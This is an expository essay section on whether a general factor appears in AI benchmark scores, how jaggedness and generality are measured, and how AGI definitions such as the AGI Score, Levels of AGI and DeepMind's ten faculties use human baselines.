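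Whiten sees a problem with the claim that social learning favours general intelligence. An animal that can copy a solution doesn't need to be clever enough to invent it. Children even copy visibly useless steps, such as tapping a box before opening it, while other apes apparently don't. Copying might therefore reduce the need for reasoning. But copying a skill usually takes practice as well as watching, so it still requires general learning.

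Knowledge from other people accounts for most of the difference in breadth of ability between a modern adult and someone who had to discover everything alone, but not for the difference between a child and a chimpanzee. Researchers have raised apes among people and spent years teaching them to communicate with symbols, and the apes have learned far less language than an ordinary child picks up without lessons. A dog may hear as much conversation as a toddler in the same house and never learn to speak. Human societies can store an enormous range of skills, but only an unusually adaptable brain can learn them.

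## AI systems as test subjects

AI researchers can look for a general factor the way psychologists do, because developers and testing companies run each new model on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Researchers can treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, then use correlations to check whether models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A general factor would be evidence of statistical generality among AI systems. Like *g* in people, it would describe differences between test-takers and wouldn't show how many things any of them can do.

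### One factor in many models

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a large study of this kind in 2024. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they cut 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard to 591, mainly by removing near-duplicates. Scores on their 12 tests correlated with one another at 0.73 on average. One general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with around 40% in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected the tests to form groups like the broad abilities of CHC theory, but they couldn't get a statistical model with those groups to fit.

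They concluded that the factor measured achievement more than intelligence. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, they thought it resembled crystallised intelligence and found little evidence of fluid intelligence. A high score might then mean that a model had learned more from its training text without being better at solving unfamiliar problems.

Later studies have also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a single creativity factor that explained 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six kinds of creative task, and that remained after a correction for fluid reasoning.

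The number of factors depends partly on the method. Ryan Burnell, Andrew Conway and others found three factors in 2023, using 29 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) mentions a study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that found eight, using a more lenient rule for deciding which factors to keep.

### What the NeuroCognition tests added

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh suspected that the ten benchmarks mostly measured the same thing, so they adapted three tests that psychologists use to measure specific mental abilities and gave them to ten models, most of them from 2025. In the first test, the test-taker identifies the missing item in a three-by-three grid of patterns. In the second, they search boxes for a hidden token without reopening boxes already found empty. In the third, they match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and the rule changes without warning.

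The models' overall scores on the new tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, so the two sets of tests ranked the models similarly. For pattern puzzles presented as pictures, the correlation was only 0.09, but that comparison included at most ten models, so the true correlation could easily be 0.6.

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people had trouble remembering the state of the game, while models had trouble using information they had already been given. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 on the box search from memory, and 0.98 when they could see a list of their earlier moves. The models always had this list, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest picture-only version. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the picture, although the text added no information.

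People also did much better on pattern puzzles with pictures (81%, in an earlier study) than on ones with letters and other symbols (about 44%), whereas the models generally did better with text. Only the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had difficulty with roughly the same versions of the tests as people did, so this difference may shrink as models improve. But the results show that people and AI systems can each have a strong general factor while solving the same problems in different ways.

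### Has the general factor weakened?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute asks whether the factor has changed over time. The main comparison uses four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
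| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that abilities rose together while every developer was using the same method, training larger networks on more text. Developers then began to specialise, and from September 2024 they released *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. These improved more on some benchmarks than on others.

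However, the figure of 64% is weak evidence because it comes from just four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models so that the four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component still reached 64% about one time in 20. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often.

A comparison on five benchmarks is somewhat better evidence, because it has seven models in each period. The first component's share fell from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 77% in the following six months. But the models' abilities might not have become less correlated. As scores approach the maximum on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and mostly noise, so the benchmark's correlations with others fall.

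Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative. But this is mostly a result of the arithmetic, because removing the first component here is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. What is left must add up to about zero, so a model above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this makes the average correlation about −0.25, and he found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59), are more informative.

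### How a factor can arise without a general mechanism

The simplest explanation for a general factor is that newer models are better at everything. Suppose four old models score (40, 40), (40, 60), (60, 40) and (60, 60) on tests of history and programming, and four new models have the same scores plus 30 points on each test. The history and programming scores are uncorrelated within each generation, but their correlation across all eight models is 0.69. Age had a similar effect in Demetriou and colleagues' study of Greek children.

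Krakauer tested this by subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark's scores. For 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive.

Zhu did a similar analysis with a July 2026 leaderboard. It had scores on all 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, and the same model could appear several times with different reasoning settings. Release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for this drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the adjustment may have made no difference.

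Adjusting for date can also remove too much, because a better general mechanism could be one of the reasons newer models are better.

Shared training data is another possible cause. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If models differ mainly in how much of this text they have absorbed, those that absorbed more will do better at law, chemistry and programming, even if they learned each subject separately. This explanation is close to Thomson's theory of bonds, with facts and patterns from the training text as the bonds.

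Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists pay attention to, and can train their models to do well on all of them. Similarly, a school that drills its pupils for every exam will get better marks in every subject than one that doesn't. Some models may even have seen the questions during training. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on later ones. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, so the models on a leaderboard are not like a random sample of people.

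### Correcting for size and for faulty tests

Kearns suspected that the general factor was mostly a measure of model size, but most of the correlation between tasks remained after he accounted for size. A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the values that training adjusts, and larger models usually do better on most tasks. He used 4,395 models and 19 tasks, most of which involved reasoning. When he removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

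Zhu also wanted to correct for poor *construct validity*, which means that a test doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to. Some benchmarks have wrong answers in their answer keys, and others have leaked into training data. He cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53% came with any evidence of validity.

Kearns's solution was a statistical model that treats each score as a mixture of ability and error, and lets an AI system's size influence its ability. It also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for their levelling off near the maximum. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in an ordinary factor analysis of the same data, but in his model the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's study is "best explained as a proxy for model scale".

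His results don't support such a strong conclusion. He also rescaled the scores without adjusting for size, and the three largest factors then held 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling broke up the dominant factor, rather than the size adjustment. His model also predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than an existing method did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even if model size explained the whole factor, it would be a real common cause, and psychologists have not established one for *g*. But a common cause of differences between models need not be a general mechanism inside any of them, since a larger network might just have room for more specialised skills.

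The cause may not matter much for ranking models. Zhu took four benchmarks that imitate paid or multi-step work and tried to predict the scores on each from the other benchmarks. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance, and three separate factors explained 81%. With some other prediction methods, the three factors did worse than the average.

### Measuring the generality of one system

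Hernández-Orallo and colleagues designed a measure that can show how general a single model is, which factor analysis can't do. The measure is based on whether the model's failures are concentrated on the harder tasks or scattered across easy and hard ones.

Let ψ(h) be the proportion of problems of difficulty *h* that a system solves. Its capability is

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh,

which is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. To measure how its successes are distributed, they calculate

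M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh,

which is larger when more of the successes are on hard problems. The *spread* is then

S = √(2M − Ψ²),

and generality is 1/S. If a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, the spread is zero and generality is infinite.

Suppose two systems resemble the two students described earlier, and each solves 50 of 100 problems spaced evenly on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10. System A solves the 50 easiest. System B solves every problem in half the subjects and none in the others, so it solves half the problems at every level of difficulty.

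| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 50 | 50 |
| Capability, Ψ | 5 | 5 |
| M | 12.5 | 25 |
| Spread, S | √(25 − 25) = 0 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality, 1/S | infinite | 0.2 |

System A is much easier to rely on because anyone who knows how difficult a problem is can predict whether A will solve it, whereas B's chances don't depend on difficulty.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and machines. In a maze test with 496 people, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. In a test of continuing letter series, two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people. The programs solved some hard series with regular steps but failed easy series of other kinds. In another set of tasks, however,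 simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

The results depend on how researchers define difficulty. They can define it by a property of the task, such as how many things a rat has to remember, or by how many test-takers fail. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs for classifying flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 with one measure of difficulty and 0.11 with another.

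If "difficult" just means difficult for people, the measure will tend to favour people. Sorting the same 100 problems by how hard they are for some other kind of mind might spread the 50 that System A can solve evenly over the whole scale. A's spread would then rise from 0 to 5, making it exactly as general as B, although none of its answers had changed.

### Jagged profiles

An AI system has a *jagged profile* if, compared with people, it is much better at some tasks and much worse at others. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, thinks the term probably came from a 2023 paper about a "jagged technological frontier", which described AI as succeeding at some tasks and failing at others that seem equally difficult.

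Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. For each task, they calculate

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation,

and cap the result at 3 in either direction. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of *z* across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above people on competition mathematics and 1.02 below them on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 and 0.47 above, for an index of 0.91. The newer model was further ahead of people on both tasks but less jagged.

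Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric", because the human average has a *z* of zero on every task and so is perfectly smooth by definition. Individual people are jagged too. If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.4, ordinary people's index on those tests will average about 0.44. Gemini 3 Pro was about twice as jagged as that. The comparison is rough, because it uses only two tasks and the mathematics scores came from unusually good mathematicians.

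Human abilities would look much more uneven if language models were the baseline. People would solve puzzles made of pictures but often fail similar ones made of symbols, and they would forget which boxes they had already opened. They also do much better on the four-card problem when the rule is about what someone may or must do than when it is abstract. A tester who expected both versions to be equally easy because they share the same logic might call human reasoning strangely unreliable.

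The Yale Review's essay says that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI. The factor studies found that benchmark scores correlate more strongly among models than test scores usually do among people, but a strong general factor is compatible with large weaknesses that all the models share. Those studies compare models with one another, while jaggedness is judged by comparing models with people. If every model scored 40 points lower on visual puzzles than people would expect from its other scores, that shared gap would not change the correlations.

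Some kinds of unevenness can be seen by comparing a system's results with each other, without a human baseline. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in wording or formatting can turn a success into a failure. In an example from The Yale Review, researchers at Apple took an arithmetic problem about picking kiwis and added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Additions like this made several models do much worse. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on an easy version of the box search, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs.

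*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the type of failure matters as well as the number. People often know where they are weak and can compensate, as when a student who gets a bad mark works harder. They also have a fair idea of what other people will find difficult, but those intuitions can be badly wrong about AI.

A failure that looks arbitrary may have an ordinary cause. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), researchers trained networks on a task that depended on certain sums, without teaching them the sums directly. The networks learned some sums better than others, which explained some of their failures on the main task. Similarly, a child who has forgotten 7 × 8 will get some long multiplications right and others wrong, even when they look equally hard.

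## AGI definitions that use people as the yardstick

Like the jaggedness index, most definitions of AGI measure machines against people. Under these definitions, a machine is AGI if it can match certain human abilities or achievements. They differ on which achievements count, which people to compare the machine with, and whether doing very well at one thing can make up for failing at another.

### What the definitions ask for

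Some definitions require a machine to match the range of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The paper scores an AI on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, each worth up to 10%, and a total AGI Score of 100% means AGI.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a different scheme, *Levels of AGI*, in 2023. It grades a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it covers. As the AI evaluation organisation METR summarises it, the lowest of the five levels, "Emerging", means matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks, and the highest, "Superhuman", means outperforming all skilled people. The levels between them require reaching the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A general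 system has to reach its level on most cognitive tasks, so AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes better than anyone can, is superhuman but narrow.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework replaces the levels with a profile. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give an AI system tasks it hasn't seen before, give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, and work out what percentage of the adults the system beats on each faculty. The framework has no official pass mark, but it describes what it would mean to score above the median, or at the 99th percentile, on all ten faculties. The paper's only profiles are of imaginary systems. When Burnell and colleagues announced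 the framework that March, they were still asking other researchers to help design tests, especially for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Other definitions are based on paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't explain how to measure "most". Suppose an economy has ten kinds of work, each worth £10 billion a year, and AI becomes better than people at six of them, or 60% of the total value. Cheap AI might then cut the price of those six by 90%, leaving them worth £6 billion together, while the other four are still worth £40 billion. The share of work at which AI outperforms people would fall to 13%, even though AI had become no less capable.

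François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". His measure accounts for what a learner already knew, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. For example, suppose two people speak Spanish equally well. One learned it in 200 hours without knowing a related language, and the other, an Italian speaker, took 1,000 hours. The first learned more efficiently. The definition has no pass mark, though Chollet wants to compare machines with people.

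ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version of these tests, puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. The higher-scoring harness preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The score on a test of learning therefore depends on what testers count as part of the system that is learning.

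| Definition | What a system has to do | Compared with | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Score (2025) | Tasks covering ten abilities | A well-educated adult | 100% |
| Levels of AGI (2023) | Most non-physical tasks | Skilled adults | A percentile for each level |
| Ten faculties (2026) | Unseen tasks for each faculty | Adults who finished secondary school | None fixed |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Outperforming them |
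| Chollet (2019) | Learn new skills efficiently | Human-like intelligence | None fixed |

### How GPT-5 scored 57%

The AGI Score is the most detailed of these definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on people because humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". They chose CHC theory because they consider it the best-supported account of human abilities. They scored GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

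| Ability | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos, understanding a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning a trip, working out a hidden rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in order, comparing melodies | 2% | 4% |
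| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising objects, rotating shapes mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

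The framework divides each ability into smaller ones with their own weights. Within on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4%, deduction 2% and planning 1%, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. What the framework calls adaptation, working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, is also worth 1%. Even with the 10% for storing new memories, only about 11% of the score directly concerns learning. The AGI Score therefore mostly measures breadth, although Hendrycks and colleagues say that people's abilities make them adaptable.

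The framework specifies tasks but has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this because a system can do well on a dataset without having the ability the dataset is supposed to measure. But this leaves a good deal to the scorer's judgment, and the researchers accept that different people could give the same system different scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish real abilities from "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories may reread a long record of earlier conversations each time, and a model that tends to invent facts may look up information online. They regard these as poor substitutes, partly because rereading becomes impractical when a task takes weeks. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, measure what a system can do regardless of how it does it, and would include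 its built-in tools.

The second approach seems better for a definition. If rereading fails on long tasks, a test with long tasks will show that. If it works, it should probably count, since people also keep diaries. How a system does a task still matters for predicting where it will fail next.

### Whether one strength can make up for a weakness

Adding up the ten scores treats them as interchangeable, so a gain of 5% in mathematics cancels a loss of 5% in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls this *compensability* and considers it a mistake, because a mind that completely lacks an essential ability isn't general, however good it is at everything else.

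One alternative is the *geometric mean*, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. Someone with 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another has an ordinary average of 0.5, but a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. For GPT-5, the calculation is

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0.

The zero for memory storage wipes out everything else. Without that ability, the geometric mean of the other nine is 58%.

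Fourati's measure covers a whole family of averages, called *generalised means*:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ability scores as fractions of full marks. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* gets smaller, low scores matter more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and at −1 it is the *harmonic mean*, which gives 0.18 for the person with 0.9 and 0.1. Fourati calculates AGI_p for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. He gives GPT-5 a total of 58%, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues published.

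| Type of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| *p* = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score (average over all *p*) | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean here is 16% rather than zero because Fourati replaces every zero with one in a million to keep the formula from breaking down. The size of this floor greatly affects the result, even though a handful of memory tests can't distinguish an ability of one in a million from an ability of 1%. With the published scores, the geometric mean is 15% using Fourati's floor and 39% using a floor of 1%. The coherence score varies less. It is about 22% with a true zero, 23% with Fourati's floor and about 36% with a floor of 1%.

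The coherence score is also very sensitive to small changes in the weakest ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its AGI Score would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 54%.

That would be reasonable if memory storage limited every other ability. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, citing the positive manifold and evidence that poor working memory limits reasoning. But the positive manifold is a pattern across many people, and it doesn't show that someone who lacks one ability will be bad at the rest. Kean and colleagues studied two people with severe aphasia who could hardly understand a sentence but solved most of the pattern puzzles.

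Blindness is an even clearer counterexample. A blind lawyer who scored zero on visual processing and got full marks for the other nine abilities would have an AGI Score of 90% but a coherence score of about 38%. It would be odd to say she lacks general intelligence. The formula treats all ten abilities alike, although some are bottlenecks for most tasks and others aren't. Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability, which makes the problem worse. GPT-5's auditory score falls from 60% to nearly zero because the model failed tests of rhythm, music and speech sounds, although it got full marks for transcribing speech.

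Fourati supports the coherence score by comparing it with other benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. These scores are closer to the model's coherence score of 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a comparison with a mathematics benchmark would have favoured 58%.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores, which avoids having to choose a formula but leaves no single number to announce.

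### Scores for newer models

The 57% describes one model from 2025, though it is often quoted as a figure for AI in general. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' official web page for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used GPT-5's profile as its "frontier-model scores". It left out vision and hearing, sorted the other eight abilities into fluid and crystallised intelligence, and calculated a score of about 54% of its human baseline. The closeness of 54% to 57% means little, because the calculation put percentages of full marks into a formula meant for IQ points.

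Some of GPT-5's low scores are probably out of date. It scored zero for adaptation and half marks for induction, but GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. That result is much weaker evidence of whether Astra would remember last week's conversation or avoid inventing facts. The AGI Society lists Astra's scores on many benchmarks but notes that nobody has tested it on some of the abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

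### Whether human categories suit machines

The AGI Score also depends on how its designers divide the mind into abilities. Three of its ten abilities concern memory, and GPT-5 did badly on all of them. If we combined those three into one ability and kept the weights equal, the same answers would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 65%. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware. If we also left it out here, the score would rise to 70%.

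Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory can't determine the right way to divide up machines' abilities, because its broad abilities come from correlations between people's test scores. Scores on two tasks may correlate because the tasks share a mechanism in the brain or because schools teach them together. Neither reason automatically applies to a language model, and Ilić and Gignac couldn't get CHC-style groups to fit the scores of the language models they tested.

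Intelligence tests also leave out what nearly every adult can do. Hendrycks and colleagues include some of these abilities, such as knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. That is sensible, but their list therefore depends partly on their own judgement about what a mind needs.

Even a good test for people may measure something else in a machine. Repeating a list of digits backwards tests working memory in a person who has to remember the digits, but it is closer to copying for a system that still has the list in its input. Psychologists call a test *measurement invariant* if the same score means the same thing in different groups. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a century of testing people can't establish this for machines. It also questions whether we can compare scores between AI systems with different designs, memories and tools.

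*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes between using a score to describe how a system did on certain tasks, which requires only careful marking, and using it to predict how the system will do elsewhere, which requires evidence from new tasks. The paper mentions a study that ranked language models by their answers to psychological questionnaires designed for people. This ranking didn't match the one based on the models' behavior on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the two ran in opposite directions. The questionnaires measured attitudes, so the result may not carry over to tests of memory or reasoning. But it shows that researchers have to check whether a test designed for people also predicts how a machine will behave.

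These objections apply less to Burnell and colleagues' list because it also draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. It does not separate short-term from long-term memory, since that distinction may reflect how brains work. Burnell and colleagues expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines, and mention machine abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world with lidar (which measures distances with laser light) or taking in text without seeing or hearing it. They admit that nobody has yet shown how weakness in each faculty affects a system's performance in real use.

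Categories of human ability are a reasonable checklist, because users will want to know if a system can't remember, plan or understand people. But scoring 57% on the checklist doesn't show that a machine has 57% of a general mind.

### Which human

"Human-level" can refer to very different people. The AGI Score uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% means mastering everything on the list, not just having a university degree. Their examples are specific to English and include the American civil rights movement and the posture of Greek statues, so they suit someone educated in a Western country. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, also compares AI with human experts at novel research and running a company, which is a much harder standard.

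The median adult lacks many learned skills, so comparing a machine with the median adult sets no standard for those skills. For example, the median adult can't speak Hungarian, so a machine that knows no Hungarian matches the median adult. *Levels of AGI* avoids this by comparing a system with people who have the relevant skill. But then the machine has to match an average translator at translation, an average accountant at accounting and an average programmer at programming, which is already more than any one person can do.

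A stricter standard is the best person at each task. Goldfeder and colleagues use this standard to argue that people aren't general, because an educated adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Beethoven himself might not have met it, since it also requires grandmaster-level chess. The strictest standard is humanity as a whole, including what thousands of people can do together over many years. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject combining everyone's knowledge and skills. Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which fits several of these standards.

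A calculation with DeepMind's ten faculties shows how much the choice matters. Suppose adults' scores on each faculty follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. These assumptions are illustrative, since Burnell and colleagues haven't published real correlations.

With a correlation of 0.5 between faculties, 1 in 11 adults is above the median on all ten. We can write each score as G + Sᵢ, where G is shared by all of a person's scores and Sᵢ is specific to faculty *i*. These parts are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered on zero. Someone is above the median on a faculty if Sᵢ is greater than −G, and above it on all ten if −G is smaller than every Sᵢ. Because the curve is symmetric, −G follows it too, so −G and the ten specific parts are equally likely to be the smallest of the eleven.

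Reaching the 99th percentile on all ten is much rarer. Its probability is

∫ φ(z) · Φ(z − 3.29)¹⁰ dz ≈ 0.0000094,

where φ is the height of the bell curve at *z*, a possible value of G, and Φ(x) is the proportion of the curve below *x*. The number 3.29 is the 99th percentile, 2.326 standard deviations, multiplied by √2 because each score is the sum of two parts. This comes to roughly 1 adult in 100,000.

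| Correlation between faculties | Above the median on all ten | At the 99th percentile on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on every faculty can match at least half of the human sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but a system exactly at the median on all ten faculties would beat only 1 adult in 11 on every one. Another 1 in 11 would beat the system on every faculty, and the other 9 in 11 would be better on some and worse on others.

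They also write that lagging behind people on even one faculty would show that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means being below the median, ten out of eleven adults can't match it either. They could reply that they are worried about serious weaknesses, not slightly below-average attention. That is a better standard, but in the same illustration, about a quarter of adults would fail it because they would be in the bottom 5% on at least one faculty.

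A system at the 99th percentile on everything would be more broadly capable than almost any individual. A baseline sample of 1,000 adults would have about a 1% chance of including anyone like it. A "human" level defined this way is a composite of different people.

Testers also have to decide which tools those people may use. Burnell and colleagues say participants should have the same tools as the AI system. Otherwise, a history test might compare an AI that can search the internet with a person relying on memory, and the AI's score would reflect its internet access as much as its own ability.

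### The charge that every definition fails

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of three basic requirements. They say a definition should be feasible, meaning that somebody could in principle build the system. It should be internally consistent, so that any system that meets it really is general. It should also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

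Goldfeder and colleagues consider the AGI Score inconsistent because a system counts as general if it matches humans, who in their view aren't general. They make the same complaint about Hassabis's definition and about Chollet, who has written that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", a phrase they consider a contradiction in terms.

The limits of human intelligence make it a contradictory yardstick for AGI only if "general" means universal. The word rarely means that, and a general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every disease. If "general" means broad, Hendrycks and colleagues can consistently say that a well-educated adult has broad intelligence and ask whether a machine's is as broad.

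Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They answer that words matter when they describe the goal of a whole field, and that calling people general encourages researchers to build systems that imitate people. This is a better argument, because a laboratory that optimised for the AGI Score would get no credit for predicting the shape of a protein, which is useful and which people can't do in their heads. The human yardstick is therefore incomplete as a research goal, but that doesn't make it inconsistent.

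They argue that definitions demanding high performance on too many tasks are infeasible, because if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. This is a fair objection to requiring a system to do well at every computable task. It is less fair when they apply it to *Levels of AGI*, which requires "a wide range of tasks", because that range can be finite. They also assume that tasks have little in common, but someone who learns to read doesn't have to learn again for each new book.

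The definition in OpenAI's charter appears twice in their table of failures. They first credit it to Morris and colleagues and call it inconsistent, because economically valuable work is only part of what a general system should do. They then credit it to OpenAI and call it impossible to assess, because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. The two verdicts are compatible, since the table lists only one failure for each entry.

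The second objection is too strong, because a tester wouldn't need to try every job. A random sample would give an estimate with a margin of error. It is harder to decide how much each job should count when AI itself changes what the jobs are worth.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). In their formal definition, SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills. A system with SAI may know no law, for example, but it must be able to learn to outperform human lawyers.

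This definition has advantages. It focuses on adaptability, which the AGI Score mostly leaves out, and it includes tasks that no human can do. It also allows a system to specialise after it has learned a task.

However, it doesn't clearly do better on their own three requirements. They say that the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited, so testing skills one by one is hopeless, whereas speed of learning is easy to measure. But a tester can only measure how quickly a system learns particular tasks, and still has to choose them. Suppose one system learns Go in a day and bookkeeping in a year, and another learns each in a month. Which one adapts faster depends on how much each task matters, and on whether speed is measured in hours, examples or the cost of electricity.

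The paper also gives two different versions of the definition. The formal one requires SAI to exceed humans at *any* task humans can do, which would include juggling and guessing the weight of a cake. The summary at the start of the paper requires this only for "anything important that we can do", which is easier to achieve but requires somebody to decide what is important. Goldfeder and colleagues say they haven't yet defined usefulness precisely, and suggest economic value or agreement within society as possibilities.

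Both of those standards come from people. A task has economic value if somebody will pay for it, and society's agreement is a human judgement. The word "superhuman" also makes human performance the pass mark. The definition doesn't specify whether a system has to outperform an average plumber or the best plumber alive, so SAI also has the problem of choosing a baseline. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress specifically against human intelligence, but their own definition requires a human comparison for every task that people can do.

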